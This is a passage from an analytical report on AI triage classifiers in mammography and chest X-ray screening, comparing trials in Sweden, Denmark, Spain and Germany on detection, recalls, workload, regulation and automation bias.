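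Some of the additional cancers were probably growing slowly and would otherwise have been found at the next screening round. Others may never have caused harm. Detecting a harmless cancer is called overdiagnosis, and it exposes a woman to treatment she does not need.

The evidence on the types of cancer is mixed. Most of the additional cancers were small invasive tumours that had not spread to the lymph nodes, which is what earlier detection should find. The classifier group also had 16 of the aggressive triple-negative cancers, against 6 in the control group. But 33 of the 53 additional invasive cancers were grade I, the grade whose cells look least abnormal. Another 23 of the additional cancers were in situ, meaning they had not grown beyond the milk ducts or lobules where they began. Discussions of overdiagnosis usually focus on in situ cancers, although both groups had 3 of the lowest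 grade.

These additional cancers also raised the measured sensitivity. If the classifier group had detected its 338 cancers but still had 93 interval cancers, as many as the control group, its sensitivity would have been 338 out of 431, or 78.4%. About two thirds of the improvement would therefore have appeared even if no interval cancer had been prevented. This makes interval cancers the first measure to check for whether more cancers went undetected after the second reader was removed.

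The next screening round will help show whether the classifier mainly found cancers earlier or mainly found harmless ones. If it mainly found them earlier, radiologists should find fewer cancers in that group next time; otherwise the number should hardly change. Allegretto's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, cuts workload* reports that Lång's team plans to study that round and is reviewing the interval cancers to see which were visible on the earlier images.

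### What MASAI leaves uncertain

MASAI tested removing the second reader together with showing readers marks on the images and scores, so its result combines at least two effects. Having one fewer reader should miss some cancers, while the marks should help the remaining readers find others. The combined effect was favourable, but a programme that introduced only the sorting might miss cancers without the compensating gain.

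A rough calculation suggests that using one reader for low-scored exams missed few cancers. In the study of 99,013 screens described earlier, the second reader increased the number of detected cancers by 13%. Single readers in MASAI found 36 cancers in the low-scored exams of the first 80,000 women, so a 13% increase would be about 5 more. The real loss may have been larger, because cancers with low scores tend to be hard to see and a reader may look less carefully at an exam that scored low. But even if a second reader would have found a third more, or 12 cancers, that loss is well below the 41 additional cancers found in the classifier group compared with the control group at that stage.

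The team may be able to separate the effects better with data it already has. The software placed no marks on exams that scored 1 to 7, so the only changes for those exams were the missing second reader and the visible low score. The control group's exams had no scores during the trial, but Lång told Allegretto that the team is now running the same classifier on them. The team can then compare exams that had one reader with similarly scored exams that had two. For about three quarters of all exams, this would come close to measuring the second reader's effect.

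Some of the gain may also have come from practice. After 80,000 women had been screened, the classifier group's detection rate was 20% higher than the control group's, and by the end it was 29% higher. Hernström and colleagues suggest that the radiologists had become used to the classifier and trusted it more as they saw the results of their recalls. But the change is small enough to be due to chance. Greater trust could also become a problem if the classifier's performance later declined.

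The new procedure might be worse at detecting one type of cancer, which the overall figures would not show. Radiologists detected 31 invasive lobular cancers with the classifier and 40 without it, although they detected more of almost every other type with the classifier. The ratio for lobular cancers is 0.77, with a confidence interval from 0.48 to 1.23, so chance could easily explain the difference, especially since the researchers compared many subtypes. Lobular cancers can look subtle on a mammogram and are more likely than most to become interval cancers. Hernström and colleagues note that a Spanish study of AI-supported reading also found relatively fewer of them, but that a Norwegian study of archived exams did not suggest that the classifier gives them low scores. The difference is worth checking in larger programmes.

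The trial also provides no evidence about rules that leave exams unread. Every scored exam still went to at least one radiologist, who could recall the woman however low the score was. Among the first 80,000 women, single readers recalled 440, of whom 114 had reported symptoms such as a lump. A radiologist reading the exam can take such a report into account, but the classifier scored only the images.

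Radiologists at a single hospital unit in Malmö read all the mammograms, which came from one manufacturer's machines. Most of these radiologists were experienced, and the programme already recalled only about 2% of women before the trial. The unit normally lets the second reader see the first reader's conclusion. If this makes the second reading less independent, it may add less than a second reading does in Norway or Germany, and those countries could lose more by dropping it.

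Lund University reports that many other Swedish regions have started to introduce AI-supported screening despite these limits. Lång describes the technical requirement as little more than connecting the software to existing systems, but the Swiss results for Philips machines suggest that the harder work comes after connecting it. CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026) reports on a much larger test, a three-year programme in England with nearly 700,000 women.

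### The Danish programme in routine use

The Capital Region of Denmark, which includes Copenhagen, introduced a similar rule without a randomised trial. Its screening programme had first used 114,421 archived exams to simulate a stricter rule, under which no radiologist would read the lowest-scored exams. For live screening, it kept at least one reader for every exam.

The new procedure began on 18 November 2021. At first, one senior radiologist read the exams that scored 5 or less, and two radiologists read the others with the classifier's help. On 3 May 2022, the programme raised the threshold so that exams scoring 6 or 7 also got only one reader. Even then, the Danish rule was more cautious than MASAI's, because two radiologists still read the exams that scored 8 or 9.

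In *Experience with introduction of AI in Breast Cancer Screening*, Vejborg (2026), who heads the programme, treats the classifier as the first reader of a low-scored exam and the radiologist as the second. The classifier can never recall a woman by itself. If the radiologist sees something suspicious, the exam goes on a consensus list, and radiologists make the final decision.

*Early Indicators of the Impact of Using AI in Mammography Screening*, by Lauritzen, Lillholm and colleagues, compared women aged 50 to 69 screened by the programme in about the year before the change with those screened in the 11 months after it. The rates of invasive and in situ cancers in this table are calculated from the paper's counts.

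| | Before the classifier | With the classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 60,751 | 58,246 |
| Median screening interval | 845 days | 993 days |
| Recall rate | 3.09% | 2.46% |
| False positives | 2.39% | 1.63% |
| Cancers detected per 1,000 women | 7.0 | 8.2 |
| Invasive cancers per 1,000 women | 5.9 | 6.6 |
| In situ cancers per 1,000 women | 1.1 | 1.7 |

The Danish programme avoided 38,977 of 116,492 readings, or 33.5%. That is a smaller share than in MASAI because only about two thirds of the exams got a single reader. As in Sweden, radiologists found more cancers while doing fewer readings. But in Denmark, in situ cancers made up about half of the increase in the detection rate, and the increase in invasive cancers alone could be due to chance.

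A before-and-after comparison is weaker evidence than a randomised trial because anything else that changed between the two periods can also affect the results. In MASAI, both groups came to the same sites in the same months, and the same radiologists read their exams. The Danish groups differed at least in the time since their previous screen, which was about five months longer for women in the second group. Their cancers had more time to grow and become visible, so the programme might have detected more cancers even without a classifier.

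Vejborg's slides address this by comparing women with similar screening intervals. Among those screened after 2.33 to 2.66 years, detection rose from 6.4 to 9.6 cancers per 1,000, which suggests that the longer wait does not fully explain the increase. But at least three quarters of the women in the second period had waited close to 2.66 years or longer, so this comparison depends on a minority who came back earlier than most and may have had a different risk of cancer. Among women who waited 2.66 to 3 years, the increase was smaller, from 6.6 to 7.7, and could easily be due to chance.

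The fall in recalls has a similar problem, because it could be partly a return to normal after an unusual year. The recall rate was 3.09% in the year before the classifier and 2.46% with it, but Vejborg gives a rate of 2.5% for the previous screening round, from 2018 to 2020. The programme gave women with a history of breast cancer priority in the year before the classifier, but their share was about the same once it was in use, so this does not explain the fall.

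The change of threshold is even harder to interpret. The recall rate fell from 2.72% to 2.29% after the programme raised the threshold. Fewer exams then had a second reader who might have asked for a recall, but the radiologists had also had almost six months to get used to the classifier. No group stayed on the old threshold, so the two effects can't be separated.

Lauritzen and colleagues followed the women for at least 180 days, long enough to count the cancers that screening found but not those it missed. RSNA's *AI Screening Assistance Could Safely Alleviate a Third of Radiologists Mammography Workload* reports that an editorial published with the study raised this point and warned that higher detection might not lead to fewer interval cancers. In February 2026, Vejborg still listed interval cancers as the next thing to examine.

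A later before-and-after study by Lauritzen, probably of the same programme, does include interval cancers. It covers 270,974 women, 156,151 of whom had AI-supported screening. It reports 36% less reading work. Interval cancers fell from 30.3% to 26.7% of all cancers, and sensitivity, which is the remaining share, therefore rose from 69.7% to 73.3%. The p-value is 0.049, just below the usual limit for statistical significance.

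The share of interval cancers fell because radiologists detected more cancers at screening, while the rate of interval cancers stayed about the same. Before the classifier, screening detected 6.5 cancers per 1,000 women, or 69.7% of the total, and the other 30.3% were interval cancers, about 2.8 per 1,000. With the classifier, screening detected 7.8 per 1,000, or 73.3%, and the other 26.7% was again about 2.8 per 1,000. The steady rate is reassuring about removing the second reader, but, as in MASAI, it is unclear how much the additional detections helped the women concerned.

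By the end of 2022, single readers in Denmark had read 53,438 low-scored exams, recalled 215 women and found 14 cancers, or about one per 3,800 exams. According to Vejborg, all 14 were new or had changed since the woman's previous mammogram. The radiologists could compare the two sets of images, but the classifier scored each exam without using the earlier ones.

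## Giving low-scored exams no human reader

The Swedish and Danish programmes kept at least one radiologist for every exam, however low its score. In 2019, researchers had already simulated removing that last reader. *Can we reduce the workload of mammographic screening by automatic identification* applied a classifier that scores exams from 1 to 10 to 2,652 archived exams, 653 of which showed cancer. If radiologists had skipped every exam that scored 5 or less, they would have read 47% fewer exams but never seen 7% of those with cancer. If they had skipped only scores of 1 and 2, they would have read 17% fewer exams and left 1% of those with cancer unseen. In connection with the large German study, AuntMinnieEurope reports more recent simulations in which the reduction was up to 57%.

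### The Córdoba trial

AITIC, the Spanish trial with a paired design, tested this rule on exams as they came in. It ran in Córdoba's screening programme from March 2022 to January 2024 and included 31,301 women. Of these, 17,333 had an ordinary digital mammogram and 13,968 had tomosynthesis, which combines X-rays taken from several angles into images of thin slices of the breast.

Every exam went through two procedures in parallel. In the standard procedure, two radiologists read the exam independently, without a classifier. In the other procedure, Transpara 1.7, the software that MASAI used, first scored the exam. Exams that scored from 1 to 7 received a normal result without a human reader, and two radiologists read the rest with the classifier's help. The figures in this table come from OncoDaily's summary of *AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis*.

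| | Standard double reading | Low-scored exams unread |
|---|---|---|
| Exams that radiologists read | 31,301 | 11,384 |
| Readings | 62,602 | 22,768 |
| Cancers detected | 198 | 228 |
| Cancers detected per 1,000 exams | 6.3 | 7.3 |
| Recall rate | 4.8% | 5.5% |
| Share of recalled women who had cancer | 13.2% | 13.2% |

The number of readings fell by 63.6%, the share of exams that scored 7 or less. In MASAI, 77% of exams scored that low, so the same rule and software would have saved considerably more work in Sweden.

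Detection rose by 15.2% (95% confidence interval, 6.6% to 24.4%). The new procedure therefore easily met the non-inferiority criterion, which allowed a fall of up to 5%, and was significantly better than standard reading.

AI-based triage failed the non-inferiority test for recalls, which allowed a rise of up to 5%. According to the abstract of *AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis*, the recall rate was 14.8% higher, with a confidence interval from 9.0% to 20.6%. The whole interval lies above the limit, so a larger trial was unlikely to have reversed the result. Allegretto, in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*, reports that the recall rate achieved non-inferiority, but the abstract states the opposite.

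The new procedure recalled about 220 more women, of whom about 30 had cancer. At the Norwegian time allowances, the 39,834 fewer readings would save about 660 hours, but the additional recalls would take up about 220 of those hours. That is a third of the saving, compared with about a tenth in MASAI. The true saving is probably somewhat larger, since a tomosynthesis exam takes longer to read than an ordinary mammogram.

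The rise may be partly due to how Córdoba decides on recalls. *Impact of real-life use of artificial intelligence as support for human reading* describes a programme without consensus meetings, in which either reader can recall a woman alone. If the classifier's marks made one radiologist more suspicious, nobody could dismiss the finding before the woman came back for tests. A programme with consensus meetings might see a smaller increase.

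### Where the additional cancers came from

The additional cancers in Córdoba must have come from the higher-scored exams, which two radiologists read with help from the classifier, because leaving an exam unread cannot reveal a cancer. A programme could probably keep that gain and still have someone read the low-scored exams. The higher detection rate is therefore good evidence for reading exams with the classifier's help, but it shows only one thing about the unread exams, which is that any losses among them were smaller than the gains elsewhere.

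The gain was also uneven, with nearly all of the trial's change in detection and recalls coming from ordinary mammograms. For these, detection rose by 1.6 cancers per 1,000 exams and the recall rate by 1.3 percentage points, or about 28 more cancers and 225 more recalls. With tomosynthesis, detection and recalls stayed about the same while readings fell by 65.5%. This may not be the better result even for a programme that mainly wants to save work, because a stable total can include cancers missed in the unread exams and a similar number gained in the others.

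As in Sweden, some of the additional cancers may have been harmless. The new procedure found 10.1% more invasive cancers and 35% more in situ cancers. With totals of 198 and 228 cancers, that works out to about 16 more invasive and 14 more in situ, so nearly half of the additional cancers were in situ. The new procedure also found a higher proportion of grade I tumours and of tumours that had not spread to the lymph nodes. That could mean earlier detection of dangerous cancers, more overdiagnosis, or both.

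### How a paired design exposes the filter's misses

In the Córdoba trial, two radiologists still read the low-scored exams as part of the standard procedure and could recall the women. Each cancer they found in these exams is one that the filter would have discarded. Their readings also protected the women, since no one depended on the classifier alone.

The detection rates alone do not show how many cancers were discarded. A net gain of 30 could mean 30 cancers gained and none lost, or 60 gained and 30 lost. *New research examines autonomous AI reading of mammograms* (2026), published by Transpara's maker, ScreenPoint Medical, compares the cancers each procedure missed. But its two counts differ by well over 30, so they cannot both be complete, and the comparison makes the new procedure look better than the detection rates justify.

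Published counts from a Swedish study show how much a small net difference can hide. *Artificial intelligence for breast cancer detection in screening mammography in Sweden* (Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues, 2023) reports on ScreenTrustCAD, which included 55,581 women at a Stockholm hospital. The study's main purpose was to test replacing one of the two radiologists who read each exam with a classifier, Lunit's Insight MMG. Both radiologists and the classifier assessed every exam independently. If any of the three flagged an exam as suspicious, two radiologists discussed it in a consensus meeting, where they could see the classifier's score and marks. The researchers could then work out what each combination of readers would have found.

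| Who judges the exam first | Exams sent to consensus | Women recalled | Cancers detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two radiologists | 4,104 | 1,629 | 250 |
| One radiologist and the classifier | 4,972 | 1,556 | 261 |
| The classifier alone | 3,162 | 861 | 246 |
| Two radiologists and the classifier | 6,002 | 1,716 | 269 |

The researchers set the non-inferiority margin at a 15% fall in detection, based on an earlier finding that the least sensitive quarter of radiologists had 15% lower sensitivity than the most sensitive quarter. They therefore accepted a loss about as large as the differences between radiologists that programmes already tolerate. One radiologist with the classifier found 4% more cancers than two radiologists (confidence interval 0% to 9% more), and the classifier alone found 2% fewer (7% fewer to 4% more), so both were non-inferior.

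The result for the classifier alone is the closest to a rule that gives low-scored exams no reader. Radiologists would have looked only at the exams it flagged, leaving about 52,400 exams, or 94%, unread. The total would have been only 4 cancers lower than with standard double reading, but the classifier passed over 23 cancers that at least one radiologist had flagged, and it flagged 19 that both radiologists had passed over. A programme that switched to the classifier alone would have lost 9% of the cancers it was finding and replaced most of them with others.

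Using the classifier alone would, however, have reduced the number of women without cancer who were called back for tests by 764, or more than half. Dembrower and colleagues also suspect that the study understated the classifier's ability. When only the classifier had flagged an exam, the radiologists in the consensus meeting knew that two colleagues had seen nothing, which may have inclined them to dismiss the flag. They recalled only 87 of the 1,898 women flagged only by the classifier, and 19 of the 87 had cancer.

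Neither study could count the cancers that every procedure missed. In Stockholm, 49,579 women had an exam that neither the radiologists nor the classifier found suspicious, and none of them had further tests. Dembrower and colleagues could therefore compare the procedures with each other but could not calculate any procedure's sensitivity. They planned a follow-up after 23 months to fill part of this gap. Even then, a paired design cannot show which procedure would have led to fewer interval cancers.

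The hospital replaced one of its two readers with the classifier in mid-2023 and kept one radiologist, according to Imaging Technology News (2024). The recall rate was 2.5% in the following months, compared with 2.8% in a similar period of 2018–19. Other changes in the five years between the two periods could explain the difference.

### Chest X-rays that a machine calls normal

Chest X-rays are a harder case for the same rule, because doctors order them for patients who already have symptoms or a known illness. In *AI Triage of Normal Chest Radiographs*, Storey, Chung and colleagues (2026) ran a classifier in shadow mode for a year at five NHS hospital sites, while radiologists reported the X-rays as usual.

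The classifier labeled 12,422 of 63,083 X-rays (20%) as normal. A hospital that stopped reading those would save far less work than Córdoba did, partly because almost half of the X-rays were abnormal according to the radiologists' reports. The developers also seem to have prioritized catching abnormal X-rays over saving work, since the classifier flagged 97% of the abnormal X-rays but also 65% of the normal ones.

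In about 750 cases, the classifier labeled an X-ray normal although the radiologist's report seemed to describe an abnormality. In 412 of these, the error came from the language software that sorted the reports. Experts reviewed the rest and judged 31 to be clinically significant misses.

Storey and colleagues give the rate of such misses as 0.05%, or 31 of 63,083 X-rays. But most of those X-rays would still have had a human reader. Among the 12,422 that would have gone unread, the rate is 0.25%, or one in 400. A hospital needs the second figure, because it describes the risk to a patient whose X-ray nobody reads. It is also a minimum, because it was measured against radiologists' reports and so excludes anything the radiologists also missed.

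Lowering the threshold further reduces the number of missed abnormalities but leaves more normal exams for humans to read. Nash, Vaz and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence*, cite studies in which classifiers flagged more than 99% of abnormal X-rays but recognised only 28% to 67% of the normal ones. They also note that there is no agreed definition of "normal". An old scar or the expected changes after an operation may count as normal in one study and abnormal in another, which affects both how much reading is saved and how many abnormalities are missed.

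### What regulators permit

US rules currently do not allow mammograms to go unread. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) classifies radiology software by its intended use. The eCFR, the online edition of the federal regulations, defines triage software as software that alerts clinicians to urgent images but "does not remove cases from a reading queue", so ordinary review remains the default for every exam. The definitions of software that marks or characterises suspicious findings also rule out replacing the clinician's review. A classifier that labels exams normal on its own fits none of these categories, so its manufacturer would presumably need a separate authorisation.

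Such an authorisation would not be enough for mammography. eCFR's *§ 900.12 Quality standards* requires every mammogram to have a written report naming the physician who interpreted it, which is impossible if no physician has read it. The interpreting physician must also have a licence and specific training.

Recent US decisions don't point towards removing the human reader. In April 2026, the FDA rejected a petition to exempt four types of radiology software from review before sale, as AuntMinnie's *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments* reports. Even the petitioner had proposed limiting use of the software to people who can interpret the images without it, and the American College of Radiology's *ACR Comments FDA CAD Petition* (2026) strongly supported that condition. Two newer systems go further by drafting whole chest X-ray reports. Palmer (2026), in *FDA gives generative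 AI in radiology two breakthrough designation nods*, reports that the FDA gave them breakthrough designation, which is meant to speed up development and review, but a radiologist still has to review the drafts.

European rules are more permissive. A product needs a CE mark, the European certificate for medical devices, which covers only specified uses. Nash and colleagues report that the company Oxipit has a CE mark for software that autonomously reports chest X-rays without abnormalities. Mammography is more restricted. ScreenPoint Medical states that neither the CE certificate nor the FDA clearance of Transpara covers leaving exams unread, so the Córdoba trial tested an unapproved use. The European Commission's screening guidelines advise against replacing double reading with a single AI-supported reader, so they do not support removing both readers.

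A certificate for the software also doesn't settle whether a hospital may use it to leave low-scored exams without a human reader. UK regulations on medical radiation require a human to sign off the evaluation of every image, so Nash and colleagues conclude that autonomous reporting is illegal there.

### Whether the last reader is worth keeping

The main argument for removing the last human reader is that radiologists are scarce. Nash and colleagues put the UK's shortfall at 30% and estimate that 330,000 X-rays there have waited more than 30 days for a report. Without a machine's report, those patients may go a month with no report at all, which also has risks. A fair comparison of machines and radiologists has to include this delay as well as the radiologists' accuracy.

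In breast screening, the time needed to keep one reader is easier to estimate. Reading Córdoba's 19,917 low-scored exams once would take about 330 hours over 22 months, or about a tenth of a full-time post. In a programme the size of the Dutch one, which screens about a million women a year, reading the same share of exams would take about 10,600 hours a year, or roughly six full-time posts. If those readers found one cancer per 5,000 exams, as single readers did among exams with the same scores in MASAI, they would find about 130 cancers a year. The number could be higher with tomosynthesis, which shows some cancers that aren't visible on an ordinary mammogram.

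Whether finding 130 cancers justifies using six radiologists depends on what the radiologists would do instead. Some of the cancers would grow so slowly that finding them at the next screening round would do little harm, and the radiologists would also recall some healthy women. But a programme short of radiologists could first try having just one read each low-scored exam. In Córdoba, that would have cut readings by 32%, about half the reduction from leaving those exams unread.

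Liability is a harder objection because better accuracy does not remove it. The instructions for existing radiology software usually make the clinician using it responsible for the decision. Nash and colleagues note that this makes little sense when no clinician sees the image, and that people disagree about whether the manufacturer or the hospital should be responsible for a miss. Members of the American College of Radiology had a related concern about the rejected petition. They feared that less official review would leave hospitals to check the software themselves, without payment, and that small practices could not do it.

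Patients may also refuse to have their exams read only by AI. UK data protection law gives people a right to opt out of significant decisions that a machine makes alone, so a hospital would need enough readers for everyone who opts out. In a survey that Nash and colleagues cite, 80% of respondents supported AI in radiology, but only 5% supported autonomous AI. The women in the Córdoba trial gave informed consent to a study in which radiologists still read every exam, so their participation is weak evidence of how many women would accept a normal result that no person had checked.

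A human reader also has information that the classifier lacks. Nash and colleagues give the example of a lifelong smoker with a cough and weight loss, who may need a CT scan even if the chest X-ray is normal. Dembrower and colleagues would not consider letting a classifier read alone unless the procedure took account of earlier mammograms, current symptoms and previous cancers. A simple routing rule can fix part of this by sending every woman who reports a lump to a radiologist, whatever her score. But the rule can only use recorded information, and it does not account for changes since an earlier mammogram.

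The last objection is that without a human reader, hospitals lose their usual way of discovering that the classifier has become worse. They normally check quality by comparing one reader's report with another's, and an unread exam has no human report to compare. Nash and colleagues propose that radiologists read a random sample of the exams the machine called normal, and that doctors be able to ask for a radiologist's opinion on any of them. They do not think hospitals can rely on staff to report errors, because staff report few problems with medical devices. A sample could work reasonably well for chest X-rays. At one significant miss per 400 exams, a sample of 4,000 would contain about ten. Cancers are much rarer among low-scored mammograms, so a useful sample would use up much of the time saved.

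## Measuring how radiologists read once a classifier has sorted the exams

When a routing rule has at least one radiologist read every exam, its safety depends on how that radiologist reads. Long before triage classifiers existed, U.S. experience showed that software that does well on test images may not help radiologists in practice.

### Early computer-aided detection

Computer-aided detection (CAD) software marks suspicious spots on an image for a radiologist to check, but doesn't reduce the number of readings. The FDA approved the first CAD product for mammography in 1998, after promising results on selected test images. In 2001, radiologists used CAD for fewer than 5% of American screening mammograms. In 2002 Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans, raised its payment for CAD, and by 2008 radiologists used it for 74% of Medicare patients' screening mammograms. CAD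 eventually cost more than $400 million a year.

The results in everyday practice were disappointing. Seven of 43 facilities in three states introduced computer-aided detection (CAD) between 1998 and 2002. Their radiologists found 4.15 cancers per 1,000 mammograms before and 4.20 after, while specificity fell from 90.2% to 87.2% and biopsies rose by about 20%. In a later analysis of 1.6 million mammograms from 90 centres, 25 of which used CAD, sensitivity again did not change and the recall rate rose from 8.4% to 8.9%, according to a summary in NEJM Clinician.

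These early results might have reflected the use of film images or radiologists who were new to the software, but CAD showed no overall benefit on digital mammograms. Between 2003 and 2009, 271 radiologists read 625,625 digital exams, about four fifths of them with CAD, and found 4.1 cancers per 1,000 exams with or without it. Among the 107 radiologists who sometimes used CAD and sometimes didn't, sensitivity was 83.3% with the software and 89.6% without. This is weak evidence that CAD made anyone worse, because it is a subgroup result from an observational study and the radiologists may have used CAD more on difficult exams. The evidence that CAD brought no overall gain is much stronger.

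Two findings help explain this. For every mark that pointed to a cancer, radiologists saw nearly 2,000 that did not, which gave them good reason to dismiss marks. And in a large reading experiment, radiologists were less likely to call a visible lesion abnormal if the software had left it unmarked, as if the missing mark had reassured them. Today's classifiers are far more accurate, and MASAI's detection results are very different from CAD's. But a low score resembles a missing mark, and radiologists often see it before they look at the image.

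### Tags and alerts in the German study

The German study, PRAIM, is the largest record so far of how radiologists read with a triage classifier in ordinary work. It ran at 12 screening sites from July 2021 to February 2023. Two radiologists still read every exam, so the classifier could change how they read but not the number of readers. For each exam, a radiologist could choose between the usual viewing software and a viewer that included the classifier. Eisemann and colleagues placed an exam in the AI group if at least one of its readers submitted the report from the classifier viewer. The AI group had 260,739 exams and the control group had 201,079. Both readers used the classifier viewer for 107,769 of the exams in the AI group.

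The viewer showed the classifier's "normal" tag in the worklist, before the radiologist opened the exam. It showed the alert only after the radiologist had judged an exam "unsuspicious", so radiologists first read the most suspicious exams without any hint from the classifier. They could then accept the alert and change their assessment, or reject it.

| Step | Exams in the AI group |
|---|---|
| Score above the alert threshold | 3,959 |
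| Alert shown after a radiologist called the exam unsuspicious | 2,233 |
| Alert accepted | 1,077 |
| Woman recalled | 541 |
| Cancer diagnosed | 204 |

The other 1,726 highly scored exams needed no alert because the radiologists using the viewer had already found something suspicious. Radiologists accepted 48% of the alerts they saw, and about one alert in 11 led to a cancer diagnosis. Of the 204 cancers, 142 were invasive and 61 were in situ.

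Some of these cancers would probably have been found without the alert, although Eisemann and colleagues write that they "would have been missed otherwise". In Germany either reader can send an exam to the consensus meeting, so the other reader may have flagged some of the 204 cases anyway. The 204 cancers amount to about 0.8 per 1,000 women in the AI group, and the study's estimate of the total gain in detection is 1.0 per 1,000, so the alert could account for most of the gain. As in Denmark, much of the gain was in situ cancers, whose rate rose from 0.8 to 1.4 per 1,000. The invasive rate rose from 4.8 to 5.2 per 1,000, which could be due to chance.

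Radiologists rejected 1,156 alerts. Some of these rejections may have kept a cancer from being discussed at the consensus meeting, while others will have spared a healthy woman a recall. The researchers plan to use two to three years of follow-up to find out which women had cancer.

The viewer also recorded reading times, with a median of 16 seconds for an exam tagged "normal", 30 seconds for one with neither a tag nor an alert, and 99 seconds for one with an alert. Clear exams are quicker to read with or without a tag, and the study could not measure times in the control group, so the gap between 16 and 30 seconds doesn't show that the tag saved time. Hovda and colleagues report a mean of 41 seconds for Norwegian readings, which radiologists did without a classifier. The German means were 39 seconds for normal-tagged exams and 67 for the rest, or about 50 overall. The comparison doesn't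 suggest that the classifier made reading faster, though the two programmes may have handled interruptions differently.

### How the radiologists' choices biased the comparison

Feedback sessions during data collection showed that some radiologists read the exams tagged "normal" in the new viewer, one after another, and then switched to their old software for the rest. They did this because annotations from one viewer did not display properly in the other, which was a nuisance in consensus meetings, and because the new viewer at first could not enlarge all four images at once. As a result, 59.4% of exams in the AI group were tagged "normal", against 53.3% in the control group. The exams most likely to contain cancer had shifted towards the control group, so a simple comparison would have understated the classifier's usefulness.

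Eisemann and colleagues had to replace their analysis plan. They simulated the radiologists' behaviour, tried several statistical methods on the simulated data and chose the only one that recovered the true effect with enough precision. The method first estimates the probability that an exam would be read with the classifier (the AI group), given its readers and whether it was tagged "normal". It then weights each exam by its probability of being in the other group. If exams of a given kind had a 90% chance of being in the AI group, each one in that group counts as 0.1 of an exam and each one in the control group counts as 0.9. Readers who nearly always or nearly never used the classifier therefore contribute little, and the result depends mainly on those who read similar exams with and without it.

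The adjustment changed the results considerably. The differences between the raw rates in this table are calculated from the study's counts.

| | AI group | Control group | Difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers per 1,000 women, raw | 6.4 | 6.0 | +8% |
| Cancers per 1,000 women, adjusted | 6.7 | 5.7 | +17.6% (+5.7% to +30.8%) |
| Recalls per 1,000 women, raw | 44.5 | 38.4 | +16% |
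| Recalls per 1,000 women, adjusted | 37.4 | 38.3 | −2.5% (−6.5% to +1.7%) |

The study's best-known finding, that radiologists detected more cancers without recalling more women, therefore depends on the statistical model. In the raw figures, recalls rose about twice as much as detection. The tags can't explain why the adjustment removed that rise, because a group with more "normal" exams should have had fewer recalls. The explanation must be mostly differences between readers. Presumably, those who used the classifier a lot would have recalled more women even without it.

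That is plausible, and the result held up when the researchers tried other statistical methods. When they replaced the classifier with a placebo in the analysis, the difference in detection was 0.8%, close to the expected zero. They take this as a sign that no bias remained. But the weights can only correct for what the study recorded. If a radiologist switched viewers because something in an opened exam looked odd, the study would have no record of that reason. MASAI didn't have this problem because a computer assigned the exams.

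### Fewer cancers among the exams tagged "normal"

PRAIM allows a rough check on whether the "normal" tag made radiologists less careful. The classifier also scored the control group's exams, so both groups contain exams tagged "normal". The rates below are calculated from the counts that Eisemann and colleagues report.

| Exams tagged "normal" | AI group | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 154,891 | 107,164 |
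| Sent to consensus | 8,032 (5.2%) | 5,454 (5.1%) |
| Recalled | 1,905 (1.23%) | 1,162 (1.08%) |
| Biopsies | 82 (5.3 per 10,000) | 86 (8.0 per 10,000) |
| Cancers found | 20 (1.3 per 10,000) | 25 (2.3 per 10,000) |

Radiologists in the AI group found cancers in these exams at about 55% of the control group's rate, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly 30% to 100%. At the control group's rate, they would have found 36 cancers instead of 20. This is what one would expect if radiologists had looked less carefully at exams they believed to be normal.

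Reduced attention doesn't explain the recalls very well. Radiologists who only glance at exams should recall fewer women, but the AI group recalled slightly more. A smaller share of its recalls found cancer, one in 95 compared with one in 46 in the control group. Radiologists who recall readily may also have used the classifier more, in which case their habits would hide a drop in attention. Or radiologists may have switched to the old software whenever they noticed something in an exam tagged normal, which would have moved the cancers to the control group without anybody overlooking one.

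The comparison also doesn't adjust for who read the exams. Some radiologists in the control group had seen the tag in the worklist before they changed software, so their readings weren't free of its influence. The numbers are small enough that if 4 of the 25 cancers had landed in the other group, the ratio would have been 0.79, well within the range of chance. The figures therefore justify further study but can't show that the tag did harm. Interval cancers among normal-tagged exams would be more informative. If the tag led radiologists to overlook visible cancers, more cancers should surface later in the AI group, although the problem of who chose which viewer would remain.

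Eisemann and colleagues calculated after the fact what would have happened if nobody had read the normal-tagged exams in the AI group, so that none of them could lead to a recall or a diagnosis. The same 20 cancers would have been missed, but detection would still have been 16.7% higher than in the control group, instead of 17.6%. The recall rate would have been 15.0% lower, and the number of readings would have fallen by 56.7%. Based on mean reading times, the time saved would be smaller, about 43%, because normal-tagged exams are quick to read.

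This calculation is somewhat circular because it estimates how many cancers would be missed in unread exams from the number radiologists found in those exams while they could see the tag. If the tag made them careless, they would have found fewer cancers, and dropping the readings would look safer than it is. At the control group's detection rate, the loss would be 36 cancers, or about 2% of all the cancers in the AI group, instead of 1.2%. Either loss is small compared with the gain from the alert, but as in Córdoba, a programme could have that gain without leaving any exams unread.

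### MASAI's visible scores

Hernström and colleagues describe showing radiologists the scores in MASAI as a way to introduce a "beneficial bias". Knowing how common cancer is among exams with a given score should help radiologists recall fewer healthy women when the score is low and miss fewer cancers when it is high.

It is statistically sound for radiologists to take the score into account when they read an exam. Among the first 80,000 women, radiologists found one cancer per 5,000 exams that scored 1 to 7, and one per 14 exams that scored 10. Suppose a faint shadow appears 20 times as often in breasts with cancer as in breasts without it. The chance that the shadow is cancer would be about 0.4% in an exam from the low group and about 60% in an exam that scored 10. A radiologist who treated both shadows alike would either recall many healthy women or miss many cancers.

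However, this calculation counts the shadow as new information, even though the classifier has already processed the image that contains it. If the low score already reflects the shadow, the radiologist shouldn't count it again. If the classifier missed the shadow, the low score is no evidence that it is harmless, and the radiologist should judge it separately from the score. Relying on the score in that case is automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output when other visible evidence contradicts it. A visible score can cause both this unwanted bias and the one intended in MASAI, sometimes in the same reader on the same day.

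MASAI's radiologists often overruled the classifier at the highest scores, recalling only 38.9% of the women whose exams had the special label. This is reassuring about needless recalls but has little bearing on low scores, where a radiologist could overlook a cancer without anyone noticing at the time. The total number of false positives was nearly the same in both groups, so the hoped-for reduction in false positives at low scores either didn't happen or was offset by an increase elsewhere.

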